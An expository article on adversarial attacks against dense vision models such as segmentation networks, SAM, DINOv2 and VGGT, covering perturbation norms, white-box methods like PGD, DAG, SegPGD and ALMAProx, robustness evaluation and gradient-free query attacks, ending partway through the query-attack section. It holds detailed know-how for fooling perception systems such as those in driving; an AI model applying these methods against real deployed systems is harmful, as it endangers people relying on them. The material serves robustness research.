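# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks on dense vision models: the size, location and transfer of perturbations

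## Dense vision models, perturbations and what an attacker may know

A dense vision model is a neural network that gives an answer for every pixel of an image, or for many regions, whereas an ordinary image classifier gives one answer for the whole image. Engineers use dense models to find road surfaces and pedestrians in dashboard video, outline organs in medical scans and estimate how far away things are. Like other neural networks, these models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. An attacker can make the output badly wrong by adding a small, computed change to the image, often too faint for a person to notice. What the attacker knows about the model under attack, called the victim, partly determines how large the change has to be, where in the image it falls and whether it also fools other models.

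### Four kinds of output

A semantic segmentation model produces a class map, a grid that gives each pixel a label such as "road" or "sky". A depth model produces a grid of the same shape with a distance in each cell. An object detector produces a list of boxes. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) represents this list as a table with one row per object found and six columns for the category, four box coordinates and a confidence score.

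The fourth output is a mask of an object the user chooses. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns a mask of the object the prompt indicates. *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* (Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues, 2024) describes SAM as an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a decoder that produces the mask. The attacker may not know which prompt the user will give, so a useful perturbation has to work for many prompts.

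An attacker needs to change only one label to fool a classifier, but a dense vision model has many targets. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which presented an early attack on both tasks, counts one target per pixel for segmentation and, for detection, a number of possible boxes that grows with the square of the pixel count. For a single 2048 × 1024 street scene from the Cityscapes dataset, the attacker therefore has more than two million conditions to meet, as Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) point out in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*. One perturbation has to meet all of them at once and will usually meet only some, so attacks are judged by how far they succeed.

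Segmentation models also use context from across the image to label each pixel. *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2024) notes that a local change can therefore spread to pixels elsewhere. A perturbation can thus cause errors outside the area it covers.

### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation, written δ, is the adversarial image minus the original. Take a grey image of four pixels with brightness values 100, 50, 200 and 30, and suppose the attacker changes them to 103, 50, 196 and 30. Then δ = (3, 0, −4, 0), and four common measures give four different sizes:

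- ℓ0 counts the values that changed: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 4.

A colour image has three values per pixel, and the same formulas run over all of them.

Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most models take inputs between 0 and 1. A limit of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second, and papers use both scales. Arnab, Miksik and Torr tested ℓ∞ limits from 0.25 to 32 on the 0–255 scale in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*. The perturbation was conspicuous at 32. At 0.25, rounding to whole numbers would usually remove it, yet every model they tested lost at least 9% of its segmentation score.

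Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes. In the four-pixel example it is (9 + 0 + 16 + 0)/4 = 6.25. On the 0–1 scale the same perturbation has an MSE 255² = 65,025 times smaller, about 0.0001, so an MSE means very little without its scale. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) fixes image quality at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, defined as 10·log₁₀(255²/MSE), but places its images on the 0–1 scale. Taken literally, this requires an MSE of 6.5, which is impossible on that scale. On the 0–255 scale the figure is plausible, since it corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about two and a half levels.

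MSE can never exceed the square of the ℓ∞ size. Every squared change is at most the largest squared change, and an average cannot be greater than its largest member:

MSE = (δ₁² + … + δ_N²)/N ≤ ‖δ‖∞²

Here N is the number of colour values. The two sides are equal only when every value changes by the full amount. In the example, 6.25 is below 4² = 16. No attack that keeps to a limit of 8 can produce an MSE above 64, so a larger figure means that the attack used a different limit or that someone mixed the scales.

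The bound is of little use in the other direction, since a perturbation with a small MSE can have a very large ℓ∞ size. When Jankowski and colleagues attacked SAM, their variant of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spread its changes over the whole image, with an average ℓ∞ size of 11.6 and an MSE of 13. Their own method, FIGA, altered only the pixels with the strongest gradients in each round. Its ℓ∞ size was 254.2, almost the full range from black to white, but its MSE was only 7.

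### Computing a perturbation

Most attackers who hold a model's weights use projected gradient descent (PGD) or a relative of it. It starts from some small or zero perturbation and repeats one update:

δₜ₊₁ = Π_ε[ δₜ + λ · sign(∇_δ L(f(x + δₜ), y)) ]

Here x is the original image, f the model, y the correct output and t the step number. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y; attackers often use the model's training loss. The gradient ∇_δ L gives, for each colour value, how fast the loss would rise as that value increased. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction (+1, −1, or 0 where the gradient is zero), and λ is the step size. The projection Π_ε cuts any change larger than the budget ε back to ε. Implementations also keep x + δ within the valid brightness range.

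An ordinary PGD attack under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a step changes a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 as much as a pixel with a gradient of 3. The attack therefore changes almost the whole image, including pixels that hardly affect the loss. Arnab and colleagues used a step of one brightness level, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten steps for a budget of 8 levels. FGSM also uses the sign of the gradient, but takes a single step of size ε.

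The update above is untargeted, so any wrong output counts as a success. For segmentation, *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) states the goal as making as many pixels as possible wrong within the budget. That count changes in discrete steps and has no useful gradient, so attackers maximise a smooth loss instead. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with a desired output y* and subtracts the gradient step instead of adding it. Rony and colleagues see a practical reason to use targets, because untargeted attacks can produce absurd class maps that a simple filter would reject, whereas a map that labels the entire scene as background looks plausible and hides every object.

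PGD is a fixed-budget attack. The experimenter chooses ε, and the attack does as much damage as it can within it. A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest δ that reaches a given amount of damage. Rony and colleagues write it as

minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to: the predicted class at pixel i differs from yᵢ for every i, and x + δ is a valid image

and they count the attack as successful once 99% of the labelled pixels are wrong. The distinction matters a great deal for any statement about size. A fixed-budget attack tends to use the budget it has, so the size of its perturbation mostly reflects the experimenter's choice of ε. Only a minimum-norm attack tries to measure how little would have been enough.

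### Counting success

The usual segmentation score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels that both the model and the correct map assign to that class is divided by the number that either assigns to it, and these ratios are averaged over the classes. If the four pixels of the earlier image are road, road, road and pole, and an attack makes the model label all four as road, then road scores 3/4 and pole scores 0. The mIoU is therefore 0.375, although three of the four pixels are still right. Rony and colleagues object to mIoU because of this bias towards small regions.

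Cai and colleagues prefer the pixel success rate, the share of pixels where the attacker gets the intended result. In the example, an untargeted attacker has a rate of 25%. For targeted attacks, they count the pixels in the chosen region that take on the desired label.

Attack success rate is the share of images on which an attack succeeds, so it depends on how success is defined. In tests on detectors, Cai and colleagues required the false object to appear in the victim object's region with an overlap above 0.3. This is far looser than requiring an attack to succeed on 99% of all pixels, and success rates measured under such different rules don't show which attack is better. Depth estimation has no classes, so researchers report the root-mean-square error of the predicted distances, which a successful attack raises.

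### What the attacker knows

Jankowski and colleagues make the usual distinction, calling an attack white-box if it assumes access to the model's weights and black-box otherwise. In practice there are at least five situations, and the PGD formula is a convenient way to tell them apart.

An attacker with the victim model's full weights can compute every term exactly, so even small perturbations can have large effects. *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) found that, with complete access to SAM, perturbations of ε = 1/255, or one brightness level, significantly altered most of its predictions.

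An attacker often knows only part of the model. Developers commonly download a public backbone, the large pre-trained network that turns an image into numerical features, and train a small private head that turns those features into a class map or a depth map. The attacker cannot compute the loss on the final output, but can compute exact gradients through the backbone and use them to alter the image so that its features move away from their original values. When Pulfer and colleagues did this to DINOv2, a widely used public backbone, mIoU on the Pascal VOC dataset fell from 81.4 to 11.6. It fell to 9.2 when the attacker also knew the head.

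Not using the head can weaken an attack more on other tasks. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) also attacked DINOv2 without the head, at a budget of 8/255. Depth error rose from 0.49 to 1.46, compared with 2.60 when the attack used the head. The two attacks were about equally effective on segmentation, where mIoU fell from 0.420 to 0.008 without the head and 0.010 with it. Both values are so close to zero that a smaller budget might still have shown a difference between the attacks.

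All this assumes that the developer left the backbone unchanged. When Pulfer and colleagues retrained all of DINOv2's weights for a classification task, the attack computed on the public version left accuracy at 92.4%, compared with 0.2% for the unchanged backbone. Lighter fine-tuning, which adds a few small matrices, gave little protection, and accuracy was 10.4%. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) studies the same problem for segmentation, where the attacker has the public SAM but does not know the task or training data of the fine-tuned model under attack.

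An attacker who has no part of the victim model can still use surrogates, which are other models he has full access to. He computes exact gradients of a surrogate instead of the victim f, and hopes that the resulting perturbation also fools the victim.

In the remaining two situations, the attacker queries the victim. If it returns scores, he can evaluate L but not its gradient. He can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly, querying again and measuring the change in L, an approach that *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists under zeroth-order methods. Doing this one colour value at a time on a 512 × 1024 image would take more than 1.5 million queries, so practical attacks need ways to use fewer. Scores can also help to make a perturbation smaller. Navaratnarajah (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, combined a search for the pixels that cause a detection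 with an existing query attack on detectors that return confidences. This reduced the ℓ0 size, given as a fraction, from 0.987 to 0.072 at a similar success rate.

If the victim model returns only final predictions, the attacker can't see its scores either. A classifier then returns a single label, which shows no progress until it changes. A dense model's output is more informative, because the attacker can count how many pixel labels or boxes have changed. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports success rates of up to 43.5% on detection and 36.0% on segmentation within 50 queries, compared with 17.0% and 4.5% for ADBA, an earlier method.

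These situations cannot be strictly ranked by how strong they make an attacker. An attacker with good surrogates and no queries may do better or worse than one with scores and no surrogates, and an attacker may also use both surrogates and scores, as Cai and colleagues do.

### The claim about size and locality

A common claim is that white-box perturbations are smaller and more localised than black-box ones. Results on SAM seem to support the claim about size, but they do not yet show how much change each kind of attacker needs, because one attack worked and the other mostly failed. Under the prompt "person", the white-box FGSM variant of Jankowski and colleagues had an MSE of 13 and left an overlap of only 1.4% between the attacked mask and the original. SimBA, a black-box query attack, had an MSE of 2,927 and left an overlap of 67%.

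A smaller perturbation is also not necessarily more localised, or vice versa. On a four-pixel image, the perturbations (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) have the same ℓ2 size and the same MSE, but the first changes every pixel equally and the second changes only one. Access to the weights doesn't determine location either. FIGA and the FGSM variant both use exact gradients from SAM, but FIGA changes selected pixels while the FGSM variant changes the whole image.

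## How exact gradients keep a perturbation small

An attacker with exact gradients can make changes where they have the most effect, and so needs a smaller perturbation. How much of the image the perturbation covers depends on how the attacker measures its size.

### The cheapest perturbation under each norm

Very close to the original image, a neural network behaves almost like a linear function. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, then

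L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Nδ_N

Suppose the prediction fails once the loss has risen by c. The attacker wants the smallest δ for which g·δ equals c, and which δ is smallest depends on the norm.

- Under ℓ2, a perturbation of a given length raises the loss most when it points in the same direction as the gradient. The solution is δ = c·g/‖g‖₂², with size c/‖g‖₂.
- Under ℓ∞, only the largest change counts, so once one value has changed by some amount, every other value can change by as much for free. The solution changes them all equally, each in the direction that raises the loss: δ = (c/‖g‖₁)·sign(g), with size c/‖g‖₁.
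- Under ℓ1, a unit of change costs the same wherever it falls, so the attacker spends everything on the value with the steepest gradient. That value changes by c/‖g‖∞ and the others stay as they were.

By Hölder's inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖_q·‖δ‖_p when 1/p + 1/q = 1. Each of the three solutions reaches this limit, so no smaller perturbation works.

The table uses an image of four pixels with gradient (8, 1, 1, 1) and a required rise of 8. It gives the three solutions, their sizes under all three norms, and the first pixel's energy share, which is its fraction of the summed squared changes.

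| Norm minimised | δ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Energy share of first pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| ℓ2 | (0.955, 0.119, 0.119, 0.119) | 1.31 | 0.977 | 0.955 | 96% |
| ℓ∞ | (0.727, 0.727, 0.727, 0.727) | 2.91 | 1.45 | 0.727 | 25% |

Each of the three solutions is the smallest under its own norm and larger than necessary under the other two. All three use the same exact gradient and raise the loss by 8, but one changes a single pixel and another changes every pixel equally. How localized a perturbation is therefore depends on the norm as well as on access to the gradient.

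The brightness range also matters because it limits how much each pixel can change. If each pixel in the example could change by at most 0.8, the first would contribute only 6.4 of the required 8, and an ℓ1 attacker would have to change two more pixels. The perturbation would be (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0), and the first pixel's share of the energy would fall to a third.

Under the same approximation, an attacker who doesn't know g and changes every value by ε in a random direction typically changes the loss by only ε‖g‖₂, because most of the contributions cancel. Half of such patterns lower the loss. An attacker who knows the correct signs can raise it by ε‖g‖₁ within the same ℓ∞ budget. The ratio between the two changes is just 1.3 in the four-pixel example, but it can be as high as √N when the gradient is spread evenly. A 512 × 1024 colour image has about 1.57 million values, so a random pattern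 might need to be over a thousand times as strong to have the same effect. This is why attackers without the weights use queries to estimate the gradient.

Xie and colleagues separated the effect of a perturbation's size from that of its arrangement. The perturbations they computed for FCN-VGG, a segmentation network, lowered its mIoU from 65.49% to 4.09%. When they randomly permuted the values of each perturbation, which leaves its size the same under every norm, mIoU was 65.47%. On one of their object detectors, the computed perturbations lowered mean average precision from 72.07% to 3.36%, while the permuted ones lowered it only to 71.97%. Almost all the damage therefore depended on the position and sign of each change.

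A linear approximation is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed it, so attacks such as PGD take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### Why fooled pixels waste the budget

A dense model has a loss for every output pixel, and the usual attack sums or averages these losses. The gradient at each colour value is then a sum of contributions from many output pixels. Raising the value may increase the loss at some of those pixels and reduce it at others, but the value can move in only one direction.

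The usual training loss, cross-entropy, makes this worse. For a pixel to which the model gives probability p of the correct class, the loss is −log p. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's score is −(1 − p), so the pixel's influence on the gradient grows as its prediction gets worse. A pixel that is still classified correctly with p = 0.9 has a factor of 0.1, while one that the attack has already caused to be misclassified, with p = 0.01, has a factor of 0.99. The second pixel therefore influences the gradient about ten times as much, although the attack has nothing more to gain from it.

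Suppose raising one colour value by one unit would lower the correct class's score by 1 at the correctly classified pixel and raise it by 1 at the misclassified pixel. The loss would rise by about 0.1 at the first pixel and fall by about 0.99 at the second. The total gradient is negative, so PGD lowers the value, which strengthens the correct prediction. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change in each value to ε, and here the attack uses that change on a pixel that was already misclassified.

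In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observed this during attacks on the segmentation network PSPNet, where misclassified pixels contributed most of the loss. PGD can still succeed, but it needs many steps for the weaker influence of the correctly classified pixels to accumulate.

### Three ways of weighting the pixels

The early attack by Xie and colleagues, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), simply leaves fooled pixels out. It works as follows:

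1. Give every target a wrong label. DAG draws a random reassignment of the classes for each image, so that every "dog" pixel might get the label "train".
2. Run the model and collect the targets that it still labels correctly.
3. For each of these, compute the gradient of the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, and add up the gradients.
4. Scale the sum so that its largest value is 0.5 brightness levels, and add it to the image.
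5. Repeat from step 2 until no target is correct, or until a limit of 200 rounds for segmentation or 150 for detection.

Step 4 keeps the proportions of the gradient, whereas PGD keeps only its signs. With the gradient (8, 1, 1, 1), one DAG step is (0.5, 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.0625). This step is proportional to the ℓ2 solution, and 96% of its energy is in the first pixel.

Xie and colleagues had to adapt DAG for detection because the detector they attacked proposes boxes before labelling them, and a perturbed image may lead it to propose new boxes that the attack had not targeted. They loosened the filter that removes overlapping proposals, which raised the number of proposals per image from around 300 to around 3,000. Most possible boxes then lay within a few pixels of one that DAG had attacked. The scores of all eight segmentation and detection networks they tested fell below 6%.

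Leaving fooled pixels out has a cost. Gu and colleagues point out that these pixels can become correct again after a few steps, because nothing in the loss keeps them wrong. Their own attack, SegPGD, divides the pixels into correct and wrong ones at every step and weights the two groups differently:

L = (1 − w) · (sum of losses over correct pixels) + w · (sum of losses over wrong pixels)

The attack divides both sums by the number of pixels. The weight w is (t − 1)/(2T), where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. In a ten-step attack, w starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 per step to 0.45. The attack therefore targets only correctly classified pixels at first. By the end it treats both groups almost equally, which keeps the fooled pixels misclassified. Two other schedules with the same start and a similar end worked about as well.

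Gu and colleagues support this with an argument about the first step. Pixels that the model gets wrong on the clean image usually stay wrong under a small change, so the attack can ignore them and use the whole step on the others. Their argument is looser for later steps, because a higher loss on the correct pixels doesn't guarantee that the model will get more of them wrong. The argument is still consistent with the measurements, in which SegPGD caused more wrong pixels than PGD after the same number of steps.

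The division into correct and wrong pixels is abrupt. With two classes, a pixel at probability 0.52 for the correct class is right and one at 0.48 is wrong, so in SegPGD's first step the weight jumps from 1 to 0 between them. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced this switch with a smooth weight. They take the model's class probabilities at a pixel as one vector, and as the other a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The weight is the cosine of the angle between them:

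weight = (probability of the correct class) / (Euclidean length of the probability vector)

CosPGD weights each pixel's loss by a cosine similarity, adds up the results and otherwise proceeds like PGD. The weight is about 0.73 when the correct class has a probability of 0.52, and about 0.68 when the probability is 0.48. A thoroughly fooled pixel, with a probability of 0.05, still has a weight of about 0.05. For a targeted attack, the weight is one minus the cosine, so the pixels furthest from the desired output count most.

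A smooth weight also makes sense for outputs that are never simply right or wrong, such as optical flow, which gives the distance and direction that each pixel moves between two video frames. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked RAFT, a flow model, to make it predict no motion anywhere. With the same budget and number of steps, PGD achieved this in some areas and left other predictions intact, while CosPGD came close to the target almost everywhere.

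SegPGD and CosPGD are fixed-budget attacks, so they do more damage within a given ε but do not search for a smaller one. DAG has no budget. In the example Xie and colleagues show, the largest change stayed below 10 brightness levels, but Rony and colleagues object that DAG only accumulates gradients until enough pixels are misclassified, with no step to reduce the size of the perturbation.

### ALMAProx and the smallest perturbation

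Rony and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that makes a model misclassify at least 99% of the labelled pixels. Their attack, ALMAProx, alternates between a step that causes misclassifications and a step that shrinks the perturbation.

To make the model misclassify pixels, the attack first computes a margin for each one. The margin is the correct class's score minus the best other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the second class is correct, it is −0.5. A negative margin means that the pixel is misclassified. Because of the division, multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the margin.

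ALMAProx also gives every pixel its own multiplier, which tends to grow while the pixel is correctly classified and shrink once it is misclassified. It can therefore put more weight on a few pixels that are hard to change, whereas SegPGD gives all correct pixels the same weight. Some pixels may be so hard to change that their multipliers would keep growing and enlarge the whole perturbation. Since the attack needs to misclassify only 99% of the pixels, it gradually stops counting the 1% with the largest margins, which can be about 21,000 pixels in a full Cityscapes image. A common scaling factor rises while fewer than 99% of the pixels are misclassified and falls once the attack reaches that share.

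Ordinary gradient descent is bad at shrinking an ℓ∞ size, because that size depends only on the largest change and its gradient ignores all the others. ALMAProx uses a proximal step, which looks for a perturbation p that stays near the current δ but has a smaller maximum:

minimise ½‖p − δ‖₂² + λ‖p‖∞ subject to: x + p is a valid image

Here λ is the step size. The solution is to choose a cap β and cut every larger change back to it. If the brightness range imposes no further limit, β is the level at which the total amount cut off equals λ. For δ = (3, 0, −4, 0) and λ = 3, a cap of 2 removes 1 from the first value and 2 from the third, a total of 3, so the result is (2, 0, −2, 0). PGD also cuts changes back to a limit, but the experimenter fixes that limit in advance, whereas ALMAProx finds a new one at each of its 500 iterations. The full algorithm also adapts the step size to each colour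 value.

Rony and colleagues compared ALMAProx with several other white-box attacks. They turned PGD into a minimum-norm attack by searching for the smallest ε at which it succeeded, and tried it with cross-entropy and with a margin loss. They also adapted PDPGD, an earlier attack with its own proximal step. The table gives the median ℓ∞ size of the perturbations in untargeted attacks, measured in brightness levels, with a failed attack counted as 255.

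| Attack | DeepLabV3+, Pascal VOC | DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | SegFormer, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.10 | 255 | 255 |
| PGD, margin loss | 7.22 | 17.75 | 84.22 |
| DAG, larger step size | 5.69 | 6.30 | 8.83 |
| PDPGD | 0.73 | 1.06 | 1.39 |
| ALMAProx | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Every attacker in this table has access to exact gradients. Even so, the DAG perturbations are about 18 to 27 times as large as those from ALMAProx, and PGD with cross-entropy failed on at least half of the Cityscapes images. Comparing one white-box attack with one black-box attack can therefore easily measure the quality of the algorithms instead of the value of access to the weights.

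Wasted budget would explain the poor results of PGD with cross-entropy. A targeted attack raises the probability of the desired label, and a pixel's influence fades as it approaches that label, so pixels that are already fooled have little further effect on the attack. On DeepLabV3+ and Cityscapes, PGD with cross-entropy did succeed in the targeted case, with a median of 3.49 levels. ALMAProx needed 1.15 levels for the targeted task and 0.24 for the untargeted one, so the targeted task was not easier in general.

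Rounding would erase a change of 0.24 levels, and Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they compared produces a valid 8-bit image. Their figures show how small a change to the clean image can make the model fail, but an attacker who saves the image in an ordinary 8-bit file must change at least some values by a full level.

Computing exact gradients for dense models also takes a lot of memory and time. For one large segmentation network, computing them on a single full-size Cityscapes image took about 22 GiB of memory. A 500-iteration attack on the whole Cityscapes validation set took around 24 hours with the largest network in the comparison.

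### Robust models and misleading gradients

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack images during training and teach the model to label the altered images correctly. Fooling a model trained this way should take larger perturbations, but this is hard to verify because an attack may fail to find a small perturbation even when one exists.

*On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) re-examined DDC-AT, a published model trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Its mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 71.70 without an attack to 28.70 under six steps of PGD with ε = 0.03, close to 8/255, and to 14.28 under 120 steps. The six-step attack reduced an ordinary model to 2.1, so that test alone made DDC-AT look moderately robust.

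Halmosi and Jelasity then tried CIRA+, an attack that raises the usual loss and also turns the backbone's features towards a random vector. It reduced mIoU to 0.53 with the same budget and 120 steps. When they took the most damaging of their attacks for each image, the average was 0.51.

They conclude that DDC-AT obfuscates its gradients, meaning that the gradient of the usual loss is a poor guide to effective perturbations. An attacker with the weights can compute this gradient exactly and still go in the wrong direction, but can also try again with a different objective.

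A model that Halmosi and Jelasity trained only on attacked images was more robust. Its mIoU averaged 10.13 under the most damaging attack for each image. But its mIoU on clean images was only 42.47, compared with 74.6 for the ordinary model.

Minimum-norm attacks can have the same problem. On DDC-AT with the PSPNet architecture, ALMAProx failed to make 99% of the pixels wrong on a significant share of the images, and the much cruder DAG was the most successful minimum-norm attack. ALMAProx did not have this problem when Rony and colleagues tested a version of DDC-AT built on DeepLabV3. On Cityscapes, it needed a median of 0.81 levels and an average of 1.01. Failures count as 255 in that average, so there can have been hardly any. The best attack on one model may therefore give a misleading result on another.

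Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, responded to this problem with SEA, an ensemble of four attacks with different losses. One of the losses leaves out pixels that are already fooled, as DAG does. They reported that evaluations using earlier attacks severely overestimate robustness.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, combined these four attacks with ALMAProx, PDPGD, two versions of DAG and two attacks of their own. They ran all ten on 22 robust models with a budget of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image. The scores fell to nearly zero for every model trained on half clean and half attacked images.

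Their results for DDC-AT with DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes varied widely with the choice of attack. The average mIoU per image was 49.63 on clean images, 45.29 under DAG with its smaller step size, 11.22 under PDPGD and 0.64 under the best single attack. Testing with only that version of DAG would have made the model look highly robust.

The two best models in the study were trained by Croce and colleagues only on attacked images, starting from an already robust backbone. The larger one still labelled 55.50% of the foreground pixels correctly under attack, compared with 88.53% on clean images. However, when Halmosi and colleagues computed mIoU for each image separately, again without the background, it fell from 43.48 to 7.51. The attacks tended to erase small objects and leave large ones partly intact, and a count of correct pixels mostly reflects the large ones. The budget needed to remove a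 small object can therefore be much lower than a model's overall score suggests.

### Knowing the model but not the prompt or image

Because SAM encodes the image separately from the prompt, the attack in *Segment (Almost) Nothing* can leave the prompt out. The attacker looks for

maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where φ is SAM's image encoder. As in the attacks on DINOv2, the features move away from their original values, so the decoder has poor features to work with whatever prompt arrives later.

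The test used 100 ADE20K images with 589 objects and gave SAM a single point inside each object. The table below shows the average overlap with the correct mask, in per cent. For the first row, the attacker computed a new perturbation for each image with 100 gradient steps. For the second row, the attacker computed one universal perturbation from 100 other images and added it to every test image.

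| Perturbation | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for each image | 59.86 | 16.71 | 11.63 | 9.42 | 7.33 |
| Universal | 59.86 | 58.98 | 45.09 | 20.08 | 11.24 |

A perturbation made for the specific image reduced overlap by 43 percentage points when limited to one brightness level. Raising the limit to eight levels reduced overlap by only nine more points.

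The universal perturbation did almost nothing at one level. At eight levels it was about as effective as an image-specific perturbation at two, so it had to be roughly four times as large to have the same effect. Under the linear approximation, it must be larger because each image has its own gradient, and no single perturbation can suit two images that need opposite changes to the same colour value. The factor of four might shrink with more computation, since *Segment (Almost) Nothing* used few training images and steps and predicts that a larger effort would produce better universal perturbations.

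The image-specific perturbations were less effective when SAM segmented several crops of an image separately and merged the results. In this mode, SAM still found some objects, especially small ones. *Segment (Almost) Nothing* suggests that the perturbation's pixels distort the features together, so a crop containing only some of those pixels is affected less. A modified attack that computed most of its steps on random crops did more damage in this mode and slightly less in the ordinary mode.

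Universal perturbations did much worse against VGGT, a model that turns one or more photographs of a scene into a 3D point cloud, depth maps and camera positions. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared them with perturbations that PGD computed for each scene. They also trained a generator, a neural network that takes the photographs and outputs a perturbation for each.

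Training the generator requires VGGT's weights. At each training step, the generator perturbs a set of photographs, VGGT reconstructs the scene, and the gradient passes back through VGGT to the generator. One term of the loss is the average distance of the reconstructed points from the origin, and minimising it makes the point cloud collapse. Other terms penalise visible changes and changes above the budget. After training, the attacker runs the generator on each new scene without computing gradients.

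The table shows the Chamfer distance between the attacked point cloud and the original one. This measure is based on the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, so higher values mean more damage. COCO, CO3D and LLFF are image datasets.

| Perturbation | COCO, 1 view | CO3D, 8 views | LLFF, 25 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.534 | 0.671 | 0.982 |
| Universal | 0.565 | 0.671 | 1.043 |
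| Per scene, 10 steps | 1.361 | 1.890 | 1.834 |
| Per scene, 20 steps | 1.535 | 1.958 | 1.925 |
| Generated | 1.566 | 2.011 | 1.910 |

The universal perturbation did little more damage than random noise, even though the attacker used VGGT's weights to compute it. The generator attack also used those weights, but it adapted the perturbation to each scene and did about as much damage as 20 steps of PGD. Song and colleagues claim that the generator achieved the highest distance in every configuration, but 20-step PGD was slightly ahead on LLFF with 25 views.

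The generator took between 50 and 500 milliseconds per scene, compared with 25 to 200 seconds for PGD, but it first needed about 20 days of training on one graphics card. It also did slightly more damage, though this may be because PGD was stopped early. In another measurement, PGD needed more than 25 steps to reach the loss that the generator achieved in one pass, so a longer PGD run might well have done more damage than the generator.

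The generated perturbation is also not especially small. Song and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.8 decibels for the finished generator, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about eight brightness levels. The largest change must be at least that big.

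## How query attacks search without gradients

An attacker who can only query the victim model has to find out by trial which way to change each colour value. This takes many queries and still gives an imperfect direction, so the perturbation has to be larger to raise the loss by the same amount.

### What a poor direction costs

The linear approximation shows how much larger. Suppose again that the prediction fails once the loss has risen by c, and let s be the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient g. A perturbation of ℓ2 size r then raises the loss by r·s·‖g‖₂, so the attacker needs

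r = c / (s·‖g‖₂)

Along the exact gradient, s is 1 and r is the smallest perturbation size that works. In any other direction, the perturbation must be 1/s times as large.

In an image with a large number of values, d, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The squared cosines between any direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random direction each averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. For a 512 × 1024 colour image, d is 1,572,864, so a random perturbation needs about 1,250 times the ℓ2 size of the optimal one to have the same effect. If a query shows that the random direction lowers the loss, the attacker can reverse every sign.

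An attacker who sees scores can do better by estimating the gradient. A widely used method, natural evolution strategies (NES), works as follows:

1. Draw a random pattern u, with one normally distributed number for each colour value.
2. Query the victim with x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small.
3. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2σ. The result is roughly g·u, the slope of the loss along u.
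4. Multiply u by this slope.
5. Repeat with new patterns and average the results.

Every term in the average contains a part that points along g and a part that points somewhere random. The parts along g add up, while the random parts partly cancel. After q patterns, the first part has a length of about ‖g‖₂ and the second a length of about ‖g‖₂·√(d/q), which gives

s ≈ √(q/(d + q))

For the 512 × 1024 image, the formula gives these values:

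| Random patterns averaged | Cosine with the gradient | Size relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 1,254 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 12.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 524,288 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

Each pattern takes two queries, so after 20,000 queries the attacker would still need a perturbation about 13 times as large as the one computed from exact gradients.

Averaging still needs far fewer patterns than guessing whole patterns and keeping the best one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* derives a number of random sign patterns sufficient to find one with a given cosine. For a 32 × 32 colour image, a cosine of 0.1 and an even chance of success, the formula gives about 15 trillion patterns. This bound is very loose, and a normal approximation gives about 46 million. Averaging would reach the same cosine with about 31 patterns.

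### Where the calculation fails

The factor of 1,250 is not a forecast for a real attack, because a step that large would usually leave both the region where the model is nearly linear and the range of valid brightness values. A query attack also has to find the gradient again as the image changes, as PGD does.

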